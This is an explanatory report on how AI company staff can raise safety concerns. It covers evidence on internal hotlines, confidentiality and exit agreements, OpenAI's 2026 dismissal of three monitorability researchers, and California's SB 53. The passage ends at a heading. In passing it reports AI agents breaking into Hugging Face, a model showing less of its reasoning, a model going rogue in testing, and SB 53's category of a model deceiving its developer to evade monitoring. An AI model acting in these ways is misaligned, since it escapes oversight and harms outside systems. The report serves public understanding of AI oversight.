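Two accounting researchers, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, provide some of the best evidence that internal reporting helps companies. They summarise their study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

Stubben and Welch obtained data on the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies. The reports concerned matters such as accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft. The researchers saw no names or report text, but they had three measures of how heavily each company used its system, including the number of reports. They then looked at the lawsuits and settlements that followed.

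Companies that used their reporting systems more had less legal trouble later. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use, which is a fairly large increase over the average company's use.

| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, even though wrongdoing should increase both. They think the reports give managers a chance to deal with a problem before anyone sues. They also found no evidence that more employees went to regulators at companies with more internal reports, which should reassure executives who worry that a hotline will encourage people to complain outside the company.

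The study can't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits, which would fit two of the other results: companies that used their reporting systems heavily were more profitable, and companies with weaker governance were less likely to use theirs actively. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that many reports are a bad sign. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) suggests that a rise in whistleblowing may mean that employees have become more willing to speak up, rather than that more people are breaking the rules.

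It is less clear how much of this carries over to AI safety. Harassment and theft are common enough for researchers to count the resulting lawsuits. A company that skips a test for bioweapons risks may face no lawsuit unless something terrible happens. Early information should help managers in both situations, but nobody has comparable data on breaches of safety frameworks.

Evidence from fraud supports the idea that insiders notice wrongdoing. *Whistleblowers Are Better Protected, but Still Face Retaliation*, from Fraud Conference News, reports that tips uncovered 43% of the cases in a large 2020 survey, more than any other method.

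### Trivial and malicious reports

An easy, anonymous channel may attract petty complaints and reports from people with grudges. These take up investigators' limited time, and a false accusation can hurt an innocent person even if investigators clear them.

Figures from the SEC lend this some support. It received about 12,200 whistleblower tips in the 2021 financial year and, at year end, was tracking about 1,300 matters in which a tip had led to an inquiry or been passed to investigators. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one matter can involve several tips and last for years, but many tips clearly led to no further action. The SEC also permanently barred two people from its programme after each filed hundreds of frivolous claims for awards.

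An AI company can handle its reports much more easily than the SEC, which takes tips from the whole world and offers very large rewards. A company hotline serves a few thousand people and usually pays them nothing. If an AI company received as many reports as the average company in ASIC's sample, it would have to handle a little over one a week.

According to the National Law Review's *A high number of internal whistleblowers "reflects a positive feedback culture within the company"*, the study of nearly two million internal reports that AIWI cites also found that reports with little information could be highly useful and that second-hand reports were more valuable to the employer. Taking second-hand reports seriously also helps protect anonymity, because a manager then can't assume that the reporter witnessed what they reported.

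An anonymous channel can still receive malicious reports, and a company can't discipline someone it can't identify. The best protection for the accused is a careful investigator who asks for evidence and keeps the allegation confidential until there is some. Making the channel harder to use would be a poor alternative because it would also deter nervous but honest employees, many of whom already seem to face discouragement. In an EY survey of 5,464 directors, managers and staff in 53 countries and territories, 54% of those who had used a hotline said they had felt pressure not to (Insurance Journal, 2024). EY didn't explain who had applied the pressure.

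### What the 75% and 95% figures mean

According to AIWI, 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers first reported internally, as did the people in 95% of retaliation cases. Neither figure measures the chance of retaliation, but they could easily frighten someone who is deciding whether to report.

The 75% figure comes from the SEC's report for 2021, but it applies to a smaller group than AIWI suggests. The SEC granted awards to 108 people that year, and about 60% of them (roughly 65) were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75% of those insiders, about 49 people, had raised their concerns internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. Those 49 were about 45% of all award recipients, and some of them may never have told anyone at the company.

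Mazzella and Schulman note in *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* that the figure had been over 80% in recent years. They read the drop as a sign that companies should improve their internal channels.

The 75% figure doesn't show how many of the 49 people faced retaliation. It also leaves out everyone whose company fixed the problem, since they had no reason to go to the SEC.

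AIWI also credits the 95% figure to the SEC, but it seems to come from lawyers who represent whistleblowers. *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, reviewed court decisions from 2010 to 2018 under two US laws that protect people who report financial wrongdoing. In 19 cases, the court or tribunal had found illegal retaliation. The whistleblower had reported only internally in 18 of them (95%), and both internally and to the government in the other. In a larger set of 102 cases, 91% of whistleblowers had reported only internally, 5% only to the government and 4% had done both.

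These percentages show how people who suffered or alleged retaliation had reported. An employee who is deciding what to do instead needs to know what percentage of all internal reporters suffer retaliation. That depends on how many people use each route. In the invented examples below, internal reporters always make up 95% of the retaliation cases.

| Internal reporters | Suffer retaliation | External reporters | Suffer retaliation | Internal share of cases |
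|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 19 (2%) | 50 | 1 (2%) | 95% |
| 950 | 380 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) | 95% |
| 950 | 95 (10%) | 20 | 5 (25%) | 95% |
| 950 | 95 (10%) | 500 | 5 (1%) | 95% |

The 95% figure could arise whether retaliation is rare or common, and whether reporting externally is more dangerous than reporting internally or much safer. Kohn and his colleagues conclude that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation, but their data can't establish this without the number of people who reported each way and faced no retaliation. Court decisions are also an unusual sample, because they leave out people who settled or never sued.

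A better figure comes from the National Business Ethics Survey of US employees in general, cited in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Year in Review*. In that survey, 21% of employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced some form of retaliation. The percentage is correctly based on people who reported, but the survey is old, relies on people's own judgement of what counts as retaliation, and covers all kinds of workplace misconduct. An AI researcher who reports that executives have hidden a dangerous test result might face a very different risk.

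### What AI company staff think of their channels

There is very little survey evidence from AI companies themselves. AIWI found that some people didn't understand their company's system, and some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or that the channel was a trap that would make their working lives harder. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". This kind of retaliation would be hard for a hotline to prevent and for an investigator to prove.

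In a survey of staff at leading AI companies, reported in AIWI's *Publications*, 100% of respondents were not confident that the government would understand their concerns or act on them. AIWI's summary doesn't give the number of respondents, so the sample may have been very small. The question was also about government rather than companies' own channels. If the result is representative, though, it makes internal channels more important, because staff who don't expect outside help have few other places to take their concerns.

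AIWI has also collected 22 whistleblowing cases from AI and technology companies. According to AIWI, in all six cases where the whistleblower's identity is public, the person tried internal channels before going outside the company, and the company eventually made some change. These cases are weak evidence that internal channels don't work, for the same reason as the SEC figure. If a company quietly fixes a problem after an internal report, the person who reported it is unlikely to become a publicly known whistleblower.

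A larger survey could show what stops people from speaking up and how companies handle their concerns. In 2026 AIWI and Coventry University invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take part, and AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

Like hotline operators, the survey's organisers have to check that respondents are genuine without learning who they are. They include questions that only someone inside the industry should be able to answer, and look for contradictory responses. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It should explain how both can be true. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it won't compare companies. That may persuade more people to take part, but they won't be able to learn from the results whether their own company's channel is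 safer than a competitor's.

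## Confidentiality agreements, dismissals and speaking in public

An employee who reports a breach internally and gets no answer may want to tell someone outside the company. What she can safely say depends partly on the contracts she has signed.

### What staff sign

AI companies generally ask new employees to sign a confidentiality agreement that forbids them to share non-public information. The companies have good reason for this, since a short description of how a model works could save a competitor months of research. But a broad agreement also covers most evidence of a broken safety commitment, because test results, draft reports and access logs are non-public.

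A non-disparagement clause forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets. Companies usually ask for one when somebody leaves, often in return for severance pay. If the engineer who couldn't find a test result resigns, her confidentiality agreement stops her from publishing the logs. A non-disparagement clause would also stop her from telling a radio interviewer that she thinks her old employer is careless.

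The penalty for breaking such a clause can be very large. AI researchers often get much of their pay as shares or similar units that vest over several years. An employee has earned a unit once it vests, but some contracts have let the company cancel it anyway. Staff at a private company may be able to sell their units only when the company organises a sale, so excluding someone from the sale can harm them almost as much as cancelling their units.

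An arbitration clause sends disputes between an employee and the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and some employees prefer to keep the dispute private. But it leaves little public record, so a colleague with the same complaint may never hear of it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) praises current federal proposals because they would bar companies from requiring employees to agree to arbitration before a dispute arises.

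In March 2025, an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, to stop promoting her memoir about the company, after Meta invoked the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The news site Vox reported in May that the agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed, which helps explain why few outsiders had heard of it.

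Kokotajlo worried mostly about where OpenAI was heading. He thought the company was "fairly close" to building AI that matches people across most kinds of work, but was not ready "to handle all that entails" (Fortune, 2024). He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what staff could publish. He could express most of these concerns without revealing a secret, which is why the non-disparagement clause mattered so much in his case.

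OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox report. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the threat should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

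Altman's point that the company never took back equity is a weak defence, because a threat this large succeeds when the people who sign keep quiet and the company never has to carry it out. It also took press coverage to end the practice. As Sayidali and colleagues note, the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported a more serious allegation. Whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. An SEC rule prohibits companies from impeding people who want to report possible violations of securities law. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

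The SEC has not announced any finding, so the allegations remain unproved. If they are accurate, the agreements interfered with reports to the government as well as public criticism, and an employee who followed the agreements would have had to warn OpenAI before reporting it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the signatories objected to confidentiality agreements so broad that staff could not speak up about risks. Whistleblower laws offered little help, since many of the risks they feared did not involve illegal activity.

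The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism, and let staff discuss risks with the public and with those same bodies as long as they protect trade secrets.
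- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The principle about confidential information is the hardest one for a company to accept. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they personally judged necessary. (He later led the company's seven-person mission alignment team, which OpenAI had dissolved by February 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026).)

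This objection has considerable merit. An employee who wants to explain why a new model is harder to monitor may have to describe its design, which competitors would like to know. Evidence about weak security or weapons risks is already sensitive in a hotline report, and publishing it would also reveal it to thieves and would-be attackers.

The signatories anticipated some of this. They wanted staff to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and accepted that people should start with an anonymous internal process once an adequate one exists. But they didn't settle who decides that the process has failed, which matters because someone who has lost an argument about risk can sincerely believe that nobody listened.

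Sending the details to an independent organisation would avoid much of the danger. Its experts could examine the evidence in private and tell the public only whether the company had a serious problem. This works only if staff can contact the organisation without losing their jobs, and whether they could do so came into question at OpenAI two years later.

These objections don't apply to the principle about criticism and vested pay, because an employee can say that a company is moving too fast without revealing a trade secret, a security flaw or dangerous research.

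### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

All three had worked on keeping AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. In July 2025 the three and other researchers from across the industry argued in a paper that this safeguard was useful but fragile. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

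| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late August | METR publishes its report on the break-in; Korbak had been its technical contact at OpenAI |
| 1 September | The Information publishes an article about the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model |
| 12 September | Altman promises outside evaluators employee-like access |
| September | OpenAI's security staff call the three into meetings and ask them to unlock their personal phones |
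| 1 October | OpenAI dismisses them; the Wall Street Journal breaks the news |
| 8 October | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies |
| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals in public |
| 22 October | The Journal reports what OpenAI found on the phones |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces a pilot with four outside evaluators |

The investigation apparently began with the article about Astra, a model that reportedly performs better because of its design but shows people less of its reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher.

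The researchers gave quite different accounts of what OpenAI told them.

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him they no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He had been talking to METR because that was his job, but the only reason he heard for his dismissal was the way he had communicated with them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his post: "No details on what I said or did or when". He also said OpenAI put nothing in writing.

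Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. He says that on his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. He says he discussed the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

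Wang, whose case has little to do with evaluators, said OpenAI fired her for getting into an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. The executive's messages then appeared in her inbox among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

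Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their account in a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source for The Information and point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them. Most of the letter is about the people still at the company. The three ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, and say clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

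OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its investigation was "thorough" and found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

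OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI thus seems to concede that this work was at least part of the complaint. But Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct without linking it to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

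Two weeks later, it emerged that security staff had found that some of the three researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) cites the Journal's report that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but did not dismiss them for that alone. The disappearing messages are the most damaging detail for the researchers, but plenty of people use the setting as an ordinary precaution, so it doesn't show that they leaked anything. Still, messages that could have cleared them, or proved OpenAI right, may no longer exist.

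OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the recipients or the rules that the researchers allegedly broke. Bloomberg reported that some of the material concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which might be very sensitive or fairly trivial. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. OpenAI could help settle this disagreement without revealing secrets by publishing the rules that applied in September.

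The public evidence isn't enough to establish who is right. The researchers have given far more detail than OpenAI, but they are describing their own conduct and have strong reason to leave out what looks bad. OpenAI has the documents but has made almost none of them public.

### Telling retaliation from discipline

A company can fire someone who has raised safety concerns if that person also did something that would have gotten anyone else fired. Employers in most of the United States can dismiss staff for almost any reason, or none, as long as the reason isn't a prohibited one, such as punishing a legally protected report. Disputes over these dismissals are therefore usually about the company's reason, which the people who know it may not want to disclose.

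OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026, a few weeks after she objected to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern at OpenAI, but acknowledge that almost no one can prove it was retaliation.

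Timing is the easiest evidence to find and to overrate. A dismissal within weeks of an objection looks suspicious, but people who raise concerns can also commit misconduct in the same month. In Beiermeister's case, it would help to know when the company's investigation began. If the male employee had complained before she objected to the launch, retaliation would be a less likely explanation. In the October case, the timing fits both misconduct and retaliation, because OpenAI acted a month after a suspected leak but also just after its safety staff had been involved in an embarrassing investigation by outsiders.

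Written reasons are useful because an employer can't easily change them later. If an employer writes in a dismissal letter that an employee sent a particular file to a particular person on 3 September, she can check the claim and respond to it. Korbak says he received nothing like this. A company may have good reasons to be vague in public, including the employee's privacy and the secrecy of the file, but it can still give the employee a specific reason in private.

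The best evidence of why a company fired someone is often how it treated other people who did the same thing. Suppose ten engineers at an AI company used an unapproved app to discuss work with outsiders, and the company warned nine and fired the tenth, who had recently reported a skipped safety test. Her use of the app would be a poor explanation for the firing, though it would be a good one if the company had fired all ten.

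Nobody outside OpenAI has this information about Signal, or about staff who opened an executive's email by mistake. There is a little evidence on the wider suspicion that OpenAI was getting rid of people for their views. In July, 394 of its employees signed a petition in favour of slowing the development of the most advanced AI. The petition used a term that Wang had coined, and there is no report that OpenAI punished anyone simply for signing it. This suggests that staff could hold such views and keep their jobs, but it doesn't show how OpenAI treated people who acted on those views by working closely with outsiders.

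The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI told him that a major reason for firing him was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security, which the company denies. OpenAI could cite the case as a precedent for punishing unauthorised sharing, while its critics could cite it as evidence that the people it punishes for leaks tend to be those who raise safety concerns.

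Under California's whistleblower rules, an employee who challenges her dismissal in court first has to show that a protected report probably contributed to it, though the report need not be the only reason. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for a legitimate reason. The rule suits these cases fairly well because the company holds the files on how it treated other employees.

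But the employee gets this help only if her report was protected. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says that California protects people who disclose information inside their company or to the government, but not people who disclose it to private third parties or the press. On this view, OpenAI could lawfully fire someone for giving information to an outside safety group, even if she did it purely for safety. The three would have a better legal case if they could show that OpenAI really fired them for raising concerns internally.

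Bullock thinks that disclosures to private groups probably shouldn't have legal protection. It would be strange if any employee could hand over trade secrets to any organisation that called itself a safety group. But this leaves a problem when the company itself invited the group in.

### Permission to talk to outside evaluators

METR can't investigate an incident at OpenAI unless people there explain what the logs mean, which systems matter and where the records have gaps. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had only six days to work on the Hugging Face break-in, so they needed someone who would answer questions quickly and frankly. Contacts who are afraid of saying too much will tend to answer only the questions they're asked.

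The problem also affects routine work. In a separate three-week pilot last summer, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. METR found vulnerabilities in the older version it examined. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the version in use, but METR had not checked this, according to EconoTimes. An engineer who works on the system could probably have told METR in a few minutes whether the fixes were in place, if she knew she was allowed to.

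Balesni's account shows why informal approval isn't enough. He understood that senior people supported his work with other companies, and he kept his managers informed. But an executive who says "sounds good" in a meeting has not told the security team, which looks for people sharing information with outsiders. If that executive later leaves, forgets or changes their mind, the employee has no proof of the approval.

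A one-page written permission could prevent most of this. In it, the company would name the organisation and the people the employee can talk to, list the material she can share, and specify which apps to use and how long to keep the messages. The company would also name someone who can answer questions about doubtful cases within a day, and promise not to discipline anyone for staying within the permission. If Korbak had had such a page, he and OpenAI could have used it to check whether his messages were allowed.

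Paperwork can slow a fast-moving investigation, and the researchers called the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented. But a company can write a short permission in an hour and amend it every day if necessary. Informal rules are quicker at first, but they lose that advantage when somebody disagrees about them.

OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 November, when it announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, disputes and publication. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, and METR's inclusion addresses that fear.

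OpenAI's programme is still fairly small. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work in which Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Several AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI acted voluntarily and the partners are credible, but agrees that it does not amount to employee-level access.

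Rules for four chosen evaluators also don't cover what an employee can say to anyone else. Balesni worked with other AI companies, and Greenblatt was an outside researcher. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included rules on outside safety organisations in general, so it should publish those rules as well.

### When staff don't trust internal channels

An employee who is unsure what to do can get advice before she reports anything. A lawyer is usually the safest person to start with, because the law protects what clients tell their lawyers. There are also services for AI staff, such as AIWI's Third Opinion, which helps people put questions to independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. An expert might tell her that an odd test result is harmless, or much worse than she thought.

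Psst, a nonprofit co-founded by Amber Scorah, lets workers store information in an encrypted "digital safe" while they decide what to do. Its lawyers can spot when several people have left similar concerns, so that those people don't have to come forward alone. Psst can't order a company to do anything, and an employee who sends it internal documents may still be breaking her contract. She can reduce that risk by starting with a general question and leaving the files where they are.

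Some staff speak to journalists instead. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be made safe enough to release. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People with direct knowledge said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

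In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The article made a private debate public without naming anyone who took part, but readers can't tell how much each source saw or how many of their colleagues disagree.

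A joint letter solves part of this problem, because readers can see how many people signed it. More than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed the July petition for a slowdown, and a company would find it hard to single out one of them. But a text that a thousand people will sign has to be fairly general. Employees can use one to argue that development is too fast, but it is a poor way to report a specific breach, such as a skipped test.

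An employee who resigns can say more in public. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in *The Atlantic* in early October that he had quit. He argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this approach no longer works now that AI is so capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one mistake from becoming a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's response that it was tightening the security of its research systems and working more with outside testers. In the same week, OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests, so its safeguards were having some effect.

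Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic a few weeks before, giving dire warnings about where the technology was heading. According to NPR, the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision, even though it was a failure at a rival company. Lawmakers noticed his resignation. People who resign can speak more freely if they haven't signed a non-disparagement agreement, but they lose access to inside information. Within a few months, neither Coxon nor Robinson will know much more than an outsider about whether their former employers are keeping their promises.

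None of these public warnings was based on a claim that a company had broken a specific clause of its safety framework. Coxon, the petitioners and the people who spoke to Axios had broader fears about the speed and direction of AI. Robinson mentioned OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue in testing, but he blamed a general lack of care rather than a breach of the Preparedness Framework. Beiermeister objected to a product launch. The three dismissed researchers came closest to such a claim when they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to evaluators, but Altman had made that promise in public statements, not in the framework.

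Employees who notice a breach of a safety commitment may report it internally or to a regulator, and the public may never hear of it. A small number of public reports would therefore not show that breaches are rare. Confidentiality agreements probably also affect which warnings become public. An employee can say that her company is moving too fast without revealing anything confidential, but to show that it broke a particular promise, she will usually need a document that she has agreed to keep secret.

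## How California law turns a company's framework into a legal duty

An employee who reports evidence of a broken commitment to the government has much better legal protection than one who goes to a newspaper, but only if the law covers what she reports. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of legal violations. Before 2026, safety frameworks were voluntary, so breaching one usually wasn't illegal. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, changed this for the largest developers.

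### From a promise to a violation

A company's framework becomes a legal duty in four steps. The first three are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the fourth is in an older law.

1. A large developer must publish a framework on how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, security of model weights, use of outside assessors and risks from models used inside the company.
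2. The developer must comply with what it has published.
3. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.
4. Under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, no employer may retaliate against an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of state or federal law. That now includes a breach of the framework.

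A developer can violate the law by breaching its own framework even if no one is hurt. But the developer, not the law, sets the standard in that framework. It has to describe its approach to each topic, and it can do so in terms too vague for staff to show a breach.

A developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. An employee therefore can't report a weaker threshold as a violation, but she could report one that the company had left unpublished for two months.

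The ban on false statements may help employees more than the duty to comply with the framework. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees have legal protection for the first time when they tell the authorities that a company's claims about its framework are wrong. If a release report describes a test as finished and the tester knows it wasn't, she can report the false statement without having to prove how dangerous the model is.

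### When a breach touches only Anthropic's RSP

Anthropic handles some of SB 53's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so breaking a promise in the RSP doesn't necessarily violate the law. An employee would need to check whether the framework Anthropic published for SB 53 contains the same promise.

If the promise also appears in the framework Anthropic publishes under SB 53, section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a breach of it. If the promise appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), she may have little protection beyond Anthropic's own commitment not to retaliate. This could happen with a late Risk Report, because the RSP calls for one every three to six months and SB 53 doesn't.

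She has a better case if someone lied, because the ban on false statements covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that its bioweapon filters covered everyone, knowing that they didn't, it could break the law even if only the RSP required the filters.

A lawyer could also argue that the RSP is a framework under the act, which defines one broadly as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks. But Anthropic would reply that the legal duty applies to the document it published to comply with the act. An employee who relies on this argument before a court has accepted it could lose her job.

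Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Once SB 53 came into force in January 2026, this gap may have violated state law as well as apparently breaching the RSP, but only if the act covered Anthropic and the company's SB 53 framework promised those filters. The good-faith exemption would probably cover the reassuring Risk Report of February 2026, since the company doesn't seem to have known about the problem.

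### Dangers that break no law

SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. It lets some employees report a danger even if the company has complied with every law.

The section protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property;
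- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. (Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.)

It isn't clear how many people this definition covers. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, since they help protect the weights. A narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks. LawAI expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to be covered, but a court may have to decide.

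A company must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgement. A company that sends individual notices must decide who should get one, so an employee who receives one has good evidence that the company considers her covered.

She can report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

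- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. As LawAI notes, a cyberattack that a criminal directs doesn't count, however much damage it does. A model that contributed to ten deaths in each of 20 unrelated incidents wouldn't count either, because no single incident would pass the threshold.

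A covered employee can take her report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list.

### The channel companies must provide

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report these dangers, or violations of the act, anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and its response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director the report accuses.

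SB 53 fills some gaps in the companies' own policies. Anthropic sets no deadlines for dealing with reports about its RSP, and OpenAI's deadlines don't apply to safety concerns. But if either company counts as a large developer, a covered employee who reports a violation of SB 53 should get monthly updates from it. OpenAI would have to send these updates even if it called its inquiry a review rather than an investigation.

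SB 53 doesn't define what makes a channel "reasonable". LawAI worries that a company could put the channel under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive who might be the subject of a report. The law also doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If only covered employees can use the channel, a manager has fewer people to suspect, so opening it to all staff would make it safer for everyone.

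Employees can bypass the company by using the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. LawAI is therefore a little harsh in criticising the state's channels for having no confidentiality requirements.

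The protection is weaker after that review. The Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list doesn't include the risk to the person who made the report.

### What happens after retaliation

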